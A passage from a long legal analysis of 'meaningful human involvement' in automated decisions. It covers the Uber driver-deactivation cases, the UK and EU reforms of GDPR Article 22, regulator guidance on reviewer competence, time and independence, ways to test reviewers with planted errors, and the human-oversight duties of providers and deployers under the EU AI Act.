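The appeal court therefore applied something like Bygrave's reading. But it was ruling on Uber's evidence, so a company with better records of what its reviewers did might win on similar facts. The drivers also won mostly information. An explanation may help a driver show that a fraud accusation was false, but it does not reopen the account.

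### The €824,990,000 fine

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), went further in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000 for taking fully automated decisions about drivers. The AP's decision is dated 17 August and became public on 21 August. The fine was the second-largest yet under the GDPR, according to Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026).

The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the French authority on behalf of more than 170 drivers, as CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) recounts. The Dutch authority, the AP, took over because Uber has its main European establishment in Amsterdam, and the two authorities worked together on the draft decision. The AP had already fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for sending data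 outside the EU.

The new decision concerns Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. To detect fraud, Uber's systems looked for drivers who took needless detours to raise the fare or accepted trips they did not mean to complete, and temporarily suspended their accounts. Low ratings also led to temporary deactivation, which became permanent if the ratings stayed low. In all of these situations the AP found, in the CNIL's words, a "complete absence of human intervention". The effect was significant because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn money through the app. The AP also found that Uber had not properly told drivers when an automated system had made the decision, according to Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*.

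Uber contests both the findings and the amount. In a Reuters report that Euronext carried, it said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. It denied ever having automated permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. According to DutchNews.nl (2026), however, Uber says it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which would suggest that it once did. Both reports paraphrase Uber, so the difference may come from the journalists. But it concerns the most serious finding, and an appeal should settle it.

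Uber also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to Euronext. That works out to about €6.5 million per driver, but the figure leaves out the drivers whom Uber suspended temporarily and the other years in the period. The GDPR also ties its maximum fines to a company's worldwide turnover, so that they deter large companies as well as small ones. Uber said in August that it would appeal, and the fine is not yet a final ruling on what happened.

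Even if it survives, it will not help much in deciding who counts as a human in the loop, because the AP found that nobody took part. The Amsterdam appeal court had a harder case, in which Uber could point to reviewers and the judges had to decide whether their work was more than a formality. A company that reads the two decisions together may conclude that the risk of a very large fine is greatest when it has no reviewers at all. That gives it a reason to hire some, but not necessarily to give them enough time.

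### The British alternative

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 later replaced Article 22 of the UK version with four new articles, which have been in force since February 2026.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. The article keeps the old threshold of a legal or similarly significant effect. Article 22B bans solely automated decisions mainly where they use sensitive data and no exception applies, but also where the controller relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis for purposes such as preventing crime. Other significant decisions may be fully automated if the controller has an ordinary legal basis and provides the safeguards in Article 22C, which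 include human intervention at the person's request. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant effect, and add to the safeguards.

| Decision with no meaningful human involvement | EU, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| A lender refuses a loan because of the applicant's income | Needs the contract exception, an authorising law or explicit consent | Generally allowed, with safeguards |
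| A benefits office suspends a payment because of income records | In practice needs an authorising law with safeguards | Generally allowed, with safeguards |
| A benefits office suspends a disability benefit because of health data | Needs explicit consent, or an authorising law that serves a substantial public interest | Needs explicit consent, or legal authority and a substantial public interest |

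The two systems give controllers different incentives. An EU lender that cannot rely on an exception has to involve a person in the decision, and may be tempted to choose somebody cheap. A British lender has less reason to pretend that a person decided, because it can admit that the decision is automated and offer a review to those who ask. That is more honest, but it also removes a reason to employ a real reviewer before the decision takes effect. For a claimant whose rent is due, the British rule replaces a human review that should have come before the decision with one that may come afterwards.

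A British controller still has some incentive to use a token reviewer, because doing so would let it escape the safeguards as well. The definition in Article 22A should make that harder, since it expressly requires meaningful human involvement. But under Article 22D a minister could declare that a particular kind of review is or is not meaningful, and the courts would have to start from that declaration. British courts are also not bound by SCHUFA, which the CJEU decided after the UK had left the EU, although they may take it into account.

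### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed a smaller change in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The change would have restated Article 22 as a rule allowing solely automated decisions under specific conditions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised this as a move away from the general ban.

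"Forbidden unless one of three exceptions applies" and "allowed only if one of three conditions is met" permit the same decisions as long as the lists are the same, so the change of wording matters less than it seems to. The new wording might still have weakened the article in borderline cases, because courts tend to read exceptions to a ban narrowly. It would also have dropped the language of a personal right.

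A second change would have had more effect. The contract exception requires the automated decision to be "necessary", and a customer can argue that automation is never necessary for a loan because bank staff could read the application. The Commission wanted to rule out that argument by letting a controller automate a decision even if a human could make it equally well. Under its proposed recital, the controller should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions, without having to consider a human alternative. Lenders would have gained most from the change, and it would not have helped a public benefits office. Uber might have argued that automatic suspensions were necessary to perform its contracts with drivers, though the drivers could still have asked for human intervention afterwards.

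The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, soon resisted. A first compromise text appeared in February 2026. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the "architecture" of Article 22. EDRi also wrote in *The Digital Omnibus* that the proposal to weaken the article was "no longer present".

By April that was only partly true. Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from the Council's presidency, describes a second text that preserves both "the prohibition with limited exemptions" and the rights-based nature of the article, two ideas that lawyers used to treat as rivals. But according to the same note, recital 38 would clarify the contract exception so that a decision can be necessary even if automation is not the only way to take it. The next draft,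 Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, keeps this clarification and restores the language of a right in the recital.

The Commission's more important change survived in the May draft, at least as a recital. Recitals do not create rules by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles, as the CJEU did with recital 71 in SCHUFA. A bank could cite the new recital if a customer complained that a loan officer could have read the application instead.

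The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. The best-publicised parts concern matters other than Article 22. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data, rejected the Commission's plan for reducing cookie banners and accepted that companies may have a legitimate interest in training AI on personal data. For Article 22, the May draft shows the direction of the negotiations but does not fix the Council's final wording, which is in the agreed text, Council document 14756/26, linked in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White).

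The European Parliament had not adopted a position by late October, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027, and only then can Parliament and the Council begin to negotiate a final law. Until they agree on that law, a bank that wants to automate its refusals must still show that automation is necessary under the present Article 22, without the help of the new recital.

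## What makes human involvement meaningful

Adding a person to a decision takes it outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if that person's involvement is real, and the regulation does not explain what counts as real. Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that neither law pays enough attention to the quality of human oversight. European regulators mostly start from WP251, guidelines that the EU's national data protection authorities last revised in February 2018. The Spanish authority (AEPD) quotes the main passage in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Under that passage, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and decisions are still solely automated if someone routinely applies a machine's profiles "without any actual influence on the result". The reviewer needs the authority and competence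 to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

WP251 covers the reviewer's authority, competence, access to information beyond the score and actual influence on the decision. Regulators have since added that the reviewer needs enough time and independence from the system's suggestion. An officer at the benefits office could meet most of these conditions and still rubber-stamp the result. For example, a well-trained officer with full power to reject a flag may have no time to open the file.

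### Which texts are binding

WP251 records how the authorities that enforce the GDPR read Article 22. A company that ignores it takes a risk, but it is not law, and a court can read the article differently. The Dutch authority, the AP, consulted on draft guidance, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025 and announced the finished version that July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The draft is a list of questions for organisations, and the AP warns against using it as a checklist. The EDPS's 2025 report describes twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight, such as that operators are free to override the system and know when they should, but it expressly offers no legal interpretation.

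In the United Kingdom, the statutory phrase "no meaningful human involvement" binds controllers, but the regulator's explanation of it is not yet binding. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) as a draft for consultation, which will inform a later statutory code. In another chapter, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO distinguishes human *involvement*, which comes before a decision, from human *intervention*, which a person can request afterwards, and says that neither may be "tokenistic".

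In 2025, California's privacy agency adopted binding regulations on technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Technology falls outside that definition if a human is involved, which requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses that already use the covered technology for significant decisions, such as lending or hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules do not apply to public bodies, such as a benefits office.

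| Text | Legal force | What the reviewer must consider | Is time a condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WP251 | Guidance from EU authorities | All the relevant data | Not expressly |
| California's regulations | Binding on the businesses they cover | The output and any other relevant information | Not expressly |
| ICO draft | Draft guidance on a binding statute | The relevant data and factors behind the decision | Not in its main list |
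| AEPD note | Advice | The person's data and context that the system left out | Yes |
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft | Advice | All relevant factors, including ones an algorithm cannot capture | Yes |
| EDPS checklist | Self-assessment for EU institutions | The grounds for each decision | Yes, through a workload limit |

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful involvement or intervention. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes this finding and explains that the committee wants a reviewer informed and independent enough to reach an objective view. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs the practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee can only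 make recommendations, and the government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

### Authority to change the outcome

The AEPD gives the example of a prisoner who applies for parole. The report on the prisoner includes an algorithm's prediction of the risk of reoffending, and a judge then decides. The judge has authority in the required sense, because she can grant parole despite a high score. A prison officer who carries out her decision can change neither the score nor the result, so he does not count as a human in the loop, however carefully he reads the report. (The AEPD calls this condition "competence", in the legal sense of having the power to act.)

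Formal authority can be hard to use in practice. The AP gives the example of a manager who learns by email that a monitoring system has rated one of his employees as underperforming. He sees at once that the system has confused two people, but nobody has told him how to correct the mistake.

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help each person received. Advisers could override the category but rarely did. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The handbook also warned advisers that the system recorded every change, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, and one adviser remembered a trainer saying that the ministry would check and that staff would "have to explain themselves".

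Offices should still record overrides. The EDPS checklist asks institutions to record and analyse all of them, since they show where the system fails. The problem in Poland was that advisers faced added work and risk only when they disagreed with the system. The AP's answer is to check the quality of reviewers' decisions without punishing them for mistakes, which would naturally extend to checking agreements as well as disagreements.

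A reviewer's options can also be too narrow. If the benefits office's screen offers only "suspend" and "do not suspend", an officer who wants to see a payslip first has no way to say so. If she notices that the model has misread the same employer's records in 30 claims, correcting them one at a time is not enough. Under the EDPS checklist, she would have "stop-the-line" authority, a factory term meaning that she could halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

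### Competence

A reviewer has to understand both the decision and the tool. The AEPD's example is a medical diagnosis, which only a health professional in the relevant specialty can dispute with real knowledge of the facts. The AP adds that reviewers should know roughly how the algorithm reaches its results, how often it is wrong and what would change its output. Without that knowledge, they would have to redo the whole assessment to judge the output.

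An ophthalmologist who knows that the eye-screening tool struggles with blurred images would meet the condition. In the Basque Country, police have used a tool called EPV-R since 2010 to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner, and judges later began to use it too. Judges have legal training and full authority, but these were not enough to meet the condition. The EDPS reports that judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret the scores and sometimes followed them uncritically.

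When no one person has both kinds of knowledge, the AP suggests a "team in the loop", in which the people who decide about individuals work with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm. That seems realistic for a hospital or a ministry, but a small employer that buys recruitment software probably has nobody to fill the technical role.

The AP cites a 2023 ruling in which an Austrian administrative court held that a controller must train and instruct its reviewers so that they do not adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

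In Britain, a rule from the *Tameside* case of the 1970s may require public officials to learn about the AI tools they use. The education secretary had ordered a council to go ahead with a plan for comprehensive schools. He thought the council could not select pupils for its grammar schools in time because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether it could manage without them. The House of Lords held that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed for the decision. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that an official who relies substantially on an AI recommendation may therefore have to ask whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as check the facts of the case.

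Unlike the safeguards in Article 22C, this duty would still apply when a human is meaningfully involved. The duty is not demanding, though. Huq accepts that courts would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it had made. A benefits office would be at some risk in court if it had never asked how many of its flags were wrong, but commissioning a mediocre study would probably be enough to protect it.

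### Information beyond the score

In WP251's example of a decision that falls outside Article 22, a system makes a recommendation, and a human reviews it and "takes account of other factors" before deciding. One of the AP's examples shows what those factors might be. An algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in later than his colleagues, and the reviewer notices that he had a dentist's appointment that day.

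Now suppose the reviewer can see only the score and the clock records. She confirms that the worker was late and approves the flag. She has looked at evidence and reached a conclusion, but she has only checked that the machine read the clock records correctly. The AP warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge whether other information is relevant.

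The texts differ on what the reviewer must consider. The ICO's draft, as the law firm Burges Salmon summarises it, requires her to consider the relevant data and factors "on which the decision was based". An officer who rereads the income records behind a flag could argue that she has done that. California's rule more clearly requires her to look beyond those records, since it also covers any other information relevant to the decision. The ICO expects reviewers to consider new evidence from the person affected, but it says this about intervention after the decision. If an employer reported three months' wages in one month, the difference could determine whether anyone looks at the claimant's payslips before or after her payments stop.

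The AP points out that too much data can overwhelm reviewers, and that asking someone for more information can burden that person. An empty address field, for instance, may look like fraud when the claimant has a protected address. A reviewer needs to recognise that possibility before making inquiries.

### Time

The four officers at the benefits office have 54 seconds per claim only if none of them takes a break. If each stops for half an hour, they work seven hours each and have 100,800 seconds in total for 2,000 claims, or about 50 seconds per claim.

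An adult reads ordinary prose at about 240 words a minute, or 200 words in 50 seconds. If the officer spends 15 of those seconds opening the file and recording the decision, she has time to read 140 words, a short paragraph. She can compare a claimant's declared income with the employer's figure. She might also spot a misplaced comma that has turned a small payment into an enormous one, an error the AP thinks a human would quickly recognise. But she cannot read a two-page letter, go through a year of payslips or telephone anyone.

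A simple program could also catch most of the errors that an officer can catch in 50 seconds. For example, a few lines of code can flag an income that is a hundred times last month's. The errors that need a person, such as those involving an unusual contract or a change in the family that the form has no box for, take longer to catch, and a very short review leaves little time for them.

In the AEPD's example, a person must check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day. That means reading 21 pages a minute, which the AEPD says would not generally be feasible. This reviewer has almost five minutes per report, nearly six times as long as the benefits officer has per claim. The time per case is therefore hard to assess without knowing how much there is to read. If a benefits file has five pages, the officer has to read six pages a minute.

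Fifty seconds is more than enough for some tasks, such as checking that a form is signed, which might take an officer ten. The EDPS similarly distinguishes checking that a photograph shows a person driving from judging whether it shows an offence. The AP therefore sets no minimum time, but wants organisations to examine the whole process, including any daily targets.

An average review time can also be misleading, because officers may divide their time unevenly. An officer could give 26 claims ten minutes each and the other 474 about 20 seconds each, and still finish on time. The office could then show a regulator 26 files with careful notes. But the AEPD requires enough time for *each* decision, and the ICO tells employers that they can either have "consistent" meaningful involvement or apply the safeguards for automated decisions. On that view, the other 474 suspensions are still solely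 automated. Concentrating on 26 claims may still be the best use of the officer's day if she picks them well. An EU office that wants to work this way should ask the legislature to authorise automation for the rest, with safeguards, instead of claiming that an officer reviewed everything.

Neither WP251 nor California's rule mentions time. A claimant's lawyer could argue that they imply a minimum review time, because nobody can consider all the relevant data in 50 seconds. The office would reply that in a routine case the relevant data are two income figures. The dispute would then be about which data are relevant.

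### Independence from the system's suggestion

Suppose a recruiter interviews an applicant and doubts that she could lead a team. He then sees that software has given her a 9 for leadership, based on the style of her cover letter. The AP uses an example like this to show how an exact number can displace a judgement that is harder to put into words. If the recruiter now changes his mind only because of the 9, the software's score has determined the decision, even though he has met every condition so far. He had the authority to decide, years of experience, an hour with the applicant and information that the software lacked.

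A radiologist who records her own reading before she sees the software's is better placed to judge independently. The EDPS reports that some hospitals encourage this order. She may still change her reading, and often should, because a good tool will sometimes detect what she missed. Independence doesn't require her to ignore the output, since WP251 accepts decisions that start from a recommendation. Her involvement is meaningful when she has her own view to compare with the output and can explain why she changed it.

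The way a screen presents a case can weaken that independence before the reviewer has read the details. The AP notes that people tend to hold on to whatever they see first, so a label such as "potential fraudster" affects how they read everything after it. A red risk score suggests guilt, and a bare 0.5 means little to someone who doesn't know how it compares with other people's scores.

Hiding the score from officers at the benefits office would not be enough, because they know that the model flagged every claim in their queue. The AP suggests adding randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select. If the office added 500 such claims to the daily 2,000, officers could no longer assume that every file was suspicious. However, they would have only 40 seconds per claim, and they would be looking through the records of 500 people whom nobody suspected.

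Reviewers also need some independence from their employer. The AEPD mentions organisations that discourage questions because they have invested in a system, or that limit how many decisions staff may dispute. In one of the AP's examples, an intermediary that handles insurance claims tells the algorithm's designers and the reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. A reviewer there could be completely uninfluenced by the algorithm and still reach the result it was built to produce, so hiding its score from the reviewer would not help the policyholder.

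### Actual use of the authority

The more sensible reading of WP251's phrase "actual influence on the result" is that the result must depend on the reviewers' assessment, so that they would have changed it if they had found a reason to. The phrase could also mean that reviewers must sometimes change the result, but an officer who properly examines ten flagged cases and finds ten overpayments has done her job, and it would be absurd to require her to release one of them as proof. The AP likewise asks that reviewers overrule the algorithm "when necessary", and California's rule requires analysis and authority but no disagreement.

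Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched welfare recipients' reported income against tax data between 2016 and 2019, lacked meaningful human involvement in either sense. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review while working under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. The Amsterdam appeal court similarly called the work of Uber's reviewers little more than symbolic.

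Controllers do not always recognise when their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions. According to Chambers, they did not realise this. An employer's sincere statement that "a recruiter always decides" is therefore weak evidence that one does.

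### What an override rate can prove

The benefits office could not tell from its 40 correct overrides how many mistakes its officers had missed, and the AP recommends using the number of overrides only as a starting point for further investigation. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. As with the Durham police tool, agreement alone does not show that the officers were deferring to the system.

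Two hypothetical benefits offices each have 2,000 flags a day and override ten of them, all correctly. Both have an override rate of 0.5 per cent.

| | Office A: accurate system, careful officers | Office B: poor system, careless officers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags in a day | 11 | 400 |
| Wrong flags that officers override | 10 | 10 |
| Share of wrong flags caught | 91% | 2.5% |
| Expected catches among 40 planted errors | About 36 | 1 |
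| Expected disagreements in 200 blind reassessments | About 1 | About 40 |

A manager can see the ten overrides but not the number of wrong flags, so she needs the tests in the last two rows.

The manager plants errors by adding 40 invented claims to the queue, each with a "suspend" recommendation that a careful officer should reject. The AP calls this "mystery shopping". Airport software similarly inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and tells screeners whether they caught them. Officers who catch 36 of the 40 planted errors are plainly reading the files, and if they also catch nine-tenths of the real errors, their ten overrides imply about 11 wrong flags. If officers catch only one of the 40 and the same share of real errors, ten overrides would imply 400 wrong flags, but an estimate from a single catch is very rough, and the manager would need to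 plant many more errors to rely on it.

This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. If she plants misplaced commas while the real mistakes are hard to spot in the payslips, the officers in office B could score 36 out of 40 and still let hundreds of wrong suspensions through.

Planted errors also cannot show whether the system is accurate when officers never override it. To find out, the manager needs a blind second assessment. She gives 200 randomly chosen flagged claims to officers who see neither the recommendation nor the first decision. At ten minutes each, this takes 33 hours, or nearly five officer-days, and longer if she mixes in unflagged claims to hide which ones the model flagged. If the second officers would have suspended only 160 of the 200, the model and its reviewers may be wrong about roughly 20 per cent of flags, with a margin of error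 of about five or six percentage points.

Some of those 40 disagreements may reflect hard cases rather than errors, because two careful people can disagree. To find out, the office can have two officers assess the same files independently, which the EDPS calls a parallel "four-eyes" check. If the officers often disagree with each other, their disagreements with the machine are less alarming.

Under Article 22, whether officers catch the planted errors matters more than how accurate the system is. If they approve all 40, nobody is really assessing the claims, and the decisions are solely automated even if 99 per cent of the genuine flags are right. An office that rarely overrides the system can still show that its reviewers assess the claims if they reliably catch planted errors. The same test could distinguish the careful bank from the careless one, which SCHUFA gave no way to do.

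Counting overrides becomes less useful once managers set a target for them. The EDPS checklist suggests override frequency as one performance indicator. An officer who has to override five per cent of her 500 claims can meet the target by releasing any 25 of them. The AP also warns that close monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm. A sudden change in the override rate may be more informative than its level, for example if overrides halve in the month after the office doubles its officers' workload.

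An organisation may have to produce this kind of evidence. In a letter of 8 August 2025, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens set out conditions for selecting people as risks, one of which was that significant consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. According to the Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, the authority was concerned that such intervention was not always present, or that the tax administration could not yet demonstrate it. An office whose officers review every claim carefully would have trouble answering the same concern if its records contained only 500 clicks a day.

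## Designing for oversight under the EU AI Act

If the benefits office's records contain only 500 clicks per officer, the company that wrote the software may be at fault for giving officers nowhere to record anything else. The GDPR places most of its duties on the office, as controller, but the AI Act also regulates the company. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, from the *deployer*, which uses it. An office that builds its own model is both. Providers and deployers each have duties of *human oversight* if the system is high-risk. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the high-risk fields, so software that suspends benefits would normally qualify.

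### The provider's duties in Article 14

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use (July 2026 version, European Commission's *Article 14* page).

The purpose of oversight under paragraph 2 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. These include risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". An officer who confirms flags without opening the file is arguably misusing the software in a way any provider could foresee, so providers should not design only for officers with plenty of time.

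Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For instance, it could program the software to give each officer no more than 45 claims a day, or it could recommend that limit in the manual, though a manager could ignore a recommendation more easily.

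Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, though only "as appropriate and proportionate". She must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions, and to interpret its output correctly. In any particular situation, she must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. She must also be able to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. Finally, she must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. This is the least demanding item, because a warning at the top of the screen could make her aware of the bias without reducing it.

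Paragraph 5 is stricter but covers only remote biometric identification, such as a stadium's cameras matching faces in the crowd against a list of banned fans. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Separate checks catch more errors. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten and they work independently, both will confirm one false match in a hundred. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and copies it half the time, the figure rises to 5.5 in a hundred.

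EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### The deployer's duties in Article 26

The benefits office, as deployer, must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission's *Article 26*). It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and tell claimants that the system is being used. If the office has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for an appropriate period of at least six months, though an office that keeps them only for the minimum period may no longer have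 them when a claimant complains.

Article 26 does not mention time, but a claimant's lawyer could argue that "necessary support" includes enough of it. The office would reply that the same article preserves its freedom to organise its own resources. But that freedom is for carrying out the provider's oversight measures, so it would be a poor defence if the manual set a limit of 45 claims a day and the office assigned 500.

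A provider has a commercial reason to leave such a limit out, because a customer who reads it will realise that the software needs 45 officers instead of four. The provider may prefer a vague instruction that "a qualified person must review each output", which makes the product look cheap to run and leaves the deployer responsible for the reviews. Deployers also take shortcuts. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams asked to document their human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough.

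### Gates and switches

Apart from the biometric check, Article 14 requires only that people be able to intervene, not that they do so. A provider can comply if an officer could have overridden the flag on a claimant's payment, even if no officer ever looked at it. The article also gives the claimant no right to have a person review the flag, although Article 86 entitles some people to an explanation afterwards.

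Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by their causal role. A human in the loop is *constitutive*, because every decision must pass through them, while a human on the loop is *corrective*, because they can intervene. Baum and Laux note that a well-known scale of automation treats this difference as just another small step. At level five, the computer acts if a human approves, and at level six, it gives the human a limited time to object before it acts.

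At the benefits office, level five means that payments continue until an officer confirms the suspension. Under level six, the flags might appear at nine and payments would stop at noon unless an officer objected. If all four officers were ill, 2,000 people would lose their payments under level six, while nobody would under level five.

Baum and Laux argue that Article 22 of the GDPR, read naturally, calls for a person whose action is needed for the process to continue, while Article 14 of the AI Act calls for a person who can intervene effectively. An officer who approves everything meets the first description, because the process stops without her click, but she is not overseeing anything. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and intervene, and in a position to do so, in order to reduce its risks substantially.

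The two categories do not fit Article 14 perfectly. Its clause on automation bias specifically mentions systems that make recommendations for people to decide on, so the legislators evidently expected some overseers to take the decisions themselves. Baum and Laux, who do not claim to be interpreting the Act's own terms, accept that one person can have both roles, but warn that she may lose the distance needed to criticise a process she is part of. They recommend that somebody else review the overall pattern of decisions, and that the software show the officer where her judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

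Even an overseer who takes no part in the decisions can lose her independence. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care and, after long use, has learned to judge danger by the system's criteria. An officer who has spent three years reading flagged claims may similarly come to judge fraud by the patterns the model flags.

### Can watching protect people better than approving?

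Baum and Laux conclude that well-run corrective oversight may protect people better than the human approval that Article 22 seems to demand. To test this on the benefits office, suppose that 200 of the day's 2,000 flags are wrong. Of these, 80 occur because the model misreads one large employer's records, and the other 120 are unrelated mistakes.

If the four officers spend 54 seconds on each flag, they might catch one in ten wrong flags and save 20 people's payments. Each officer would catch about two of the employer's cases and might never notice that they are linked.

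Now suppose that the officers stop approving flags and instead check a random sample before any payments stop. At ten minutes each, they can read 180 of the 2,000 files. If they recognise every mistake they see, they will find about 18, seven of them from the same employer. Seven similar mistakes are hard to miss, so the officers hold all of that employer's flags and save 80 people's payments. They also correct the 11 or so unrelated mistakes in the sample, so about 91 people keep their payments instead of 20.

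Sampling loses its advantage if the errors are unrelated. With 200 such errors, sampling saves 18 people and hurried approval saves 20. If the office hired 45 officers to spend ten minutes on every claim, they could save all 200, whatever the cause of the errors.

The claim is right about systematic errors and rushed reviewers, but Baum and Laux compare careful monitoring with careless approval. A supervisor who never opens the dashboard is no better than an officer who clicks "confirm" all day. She may be worse for claimants, because the system stops their payments unless she intervenes. The comparison also relies on the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR alone, whereas European regulators already interpret the article to mean that token review does not count as human involvement.

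The office could not simply choose the better method anyway, because it must still comply with the GDPR. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) restates that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR. If the officers review only a sample of 180 claims, the other 1,820 suspensions almost certainly need an authorising law. Without one, the GDPR requires officers who genuinely decide each case, and the AI Act requires people who can oversee the system. Assigning the pattern-spotting to someone outside the team of four would meet both requirements better than giving it to the same tired officers.

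### What the provider decides before the sale

Before the office hires or trains anyone, the provider has made many of the decisions that determine what an officer can do. The table gives two versions of each decision.

| Design choice | Cheaper version | Version that helps the officer judge |
|---|---|---|
| What the screen shows first | A red "suspend" label and the score | The claim and the income records, then the recommendation |
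| How it explains a flag | "Risk: 0.87" | The figures that conflict, and how often such flags have been wrong |
| Which answers she can give | "Confirm" or "reject" | Also "ask the claimant" and "report a fault in the model" |
| When she gives reasons | Only when she rejects a flag | For either answer |
| What she can undo | Nothing once the payment run has started | Any suspension, with the missing money paid the same day |
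| What the stop button does | Closes the program, while queued suspensions go ahead | Halts the run and holds every queued suspension |

Article 14 clearly rules out some weaker forms of human oversight. An officer who cannot undo a suspension cannot "reverse" the output, and a stop button is inadequate if queued suspensions still go ahead. It is less certain that the article requires a particular screen order or the rule on reasons. The provider could argue that a warning about automation bias is enough, since the article requires only awareness.

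Requiring reasons also takes time. If an officer needs 20 seconds to type one, 500 claims take two hours and 47 minutes, or 37 per cent of her working day. Asking for reasons only when she rejects a flag would take very little time, but it would encourage her to agree, as it could with doctors. A menu of short reasons for both answers would be quicker than typing and take equal time for either answer, though officers may learn to pick the first item. The provider could instead ask for a written reason in one case in 20, chosen at random from both agreements and rejections, which would take each officer about eight minutes a day.

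The stop button requires the provider to decide what counts as a safe state. For a driverless car, that might mean parking at the roadside. At the benefits office, the claimant is safest if payments continue, while the treasury might prefer to hold them until someone has checked. Continuing payments fits Article 14 better, since the article aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Timing also matters, because if the office sends its payment file to the bank at six in the morning and the officers arrive at nine, they cannot use the button to affect payments until the following day.

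Some providers may not know enough about their own product to make these choices well. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) draws on work with a bank's developers and compliance staff on software that ranks job applicants using another company's general-purpose model. The researchers warn that the software's provider may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. The recruiter overseeing the ranking may then struggle to understand its limits.

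### When the system takes thousands of steps

Suppose the office replaces its nightly model with an *agent*, an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many actions on its own. For each suspicious claim, the agent searches tax records, writes to the employer, asks the claimant for documents, reads the replies and schedules a suspension. At 30 steps per claim, 2,000 claims a day would involve 60,000 steps. If four officers sharing the work had to approve every step, they would have 1.8 seconds per step.

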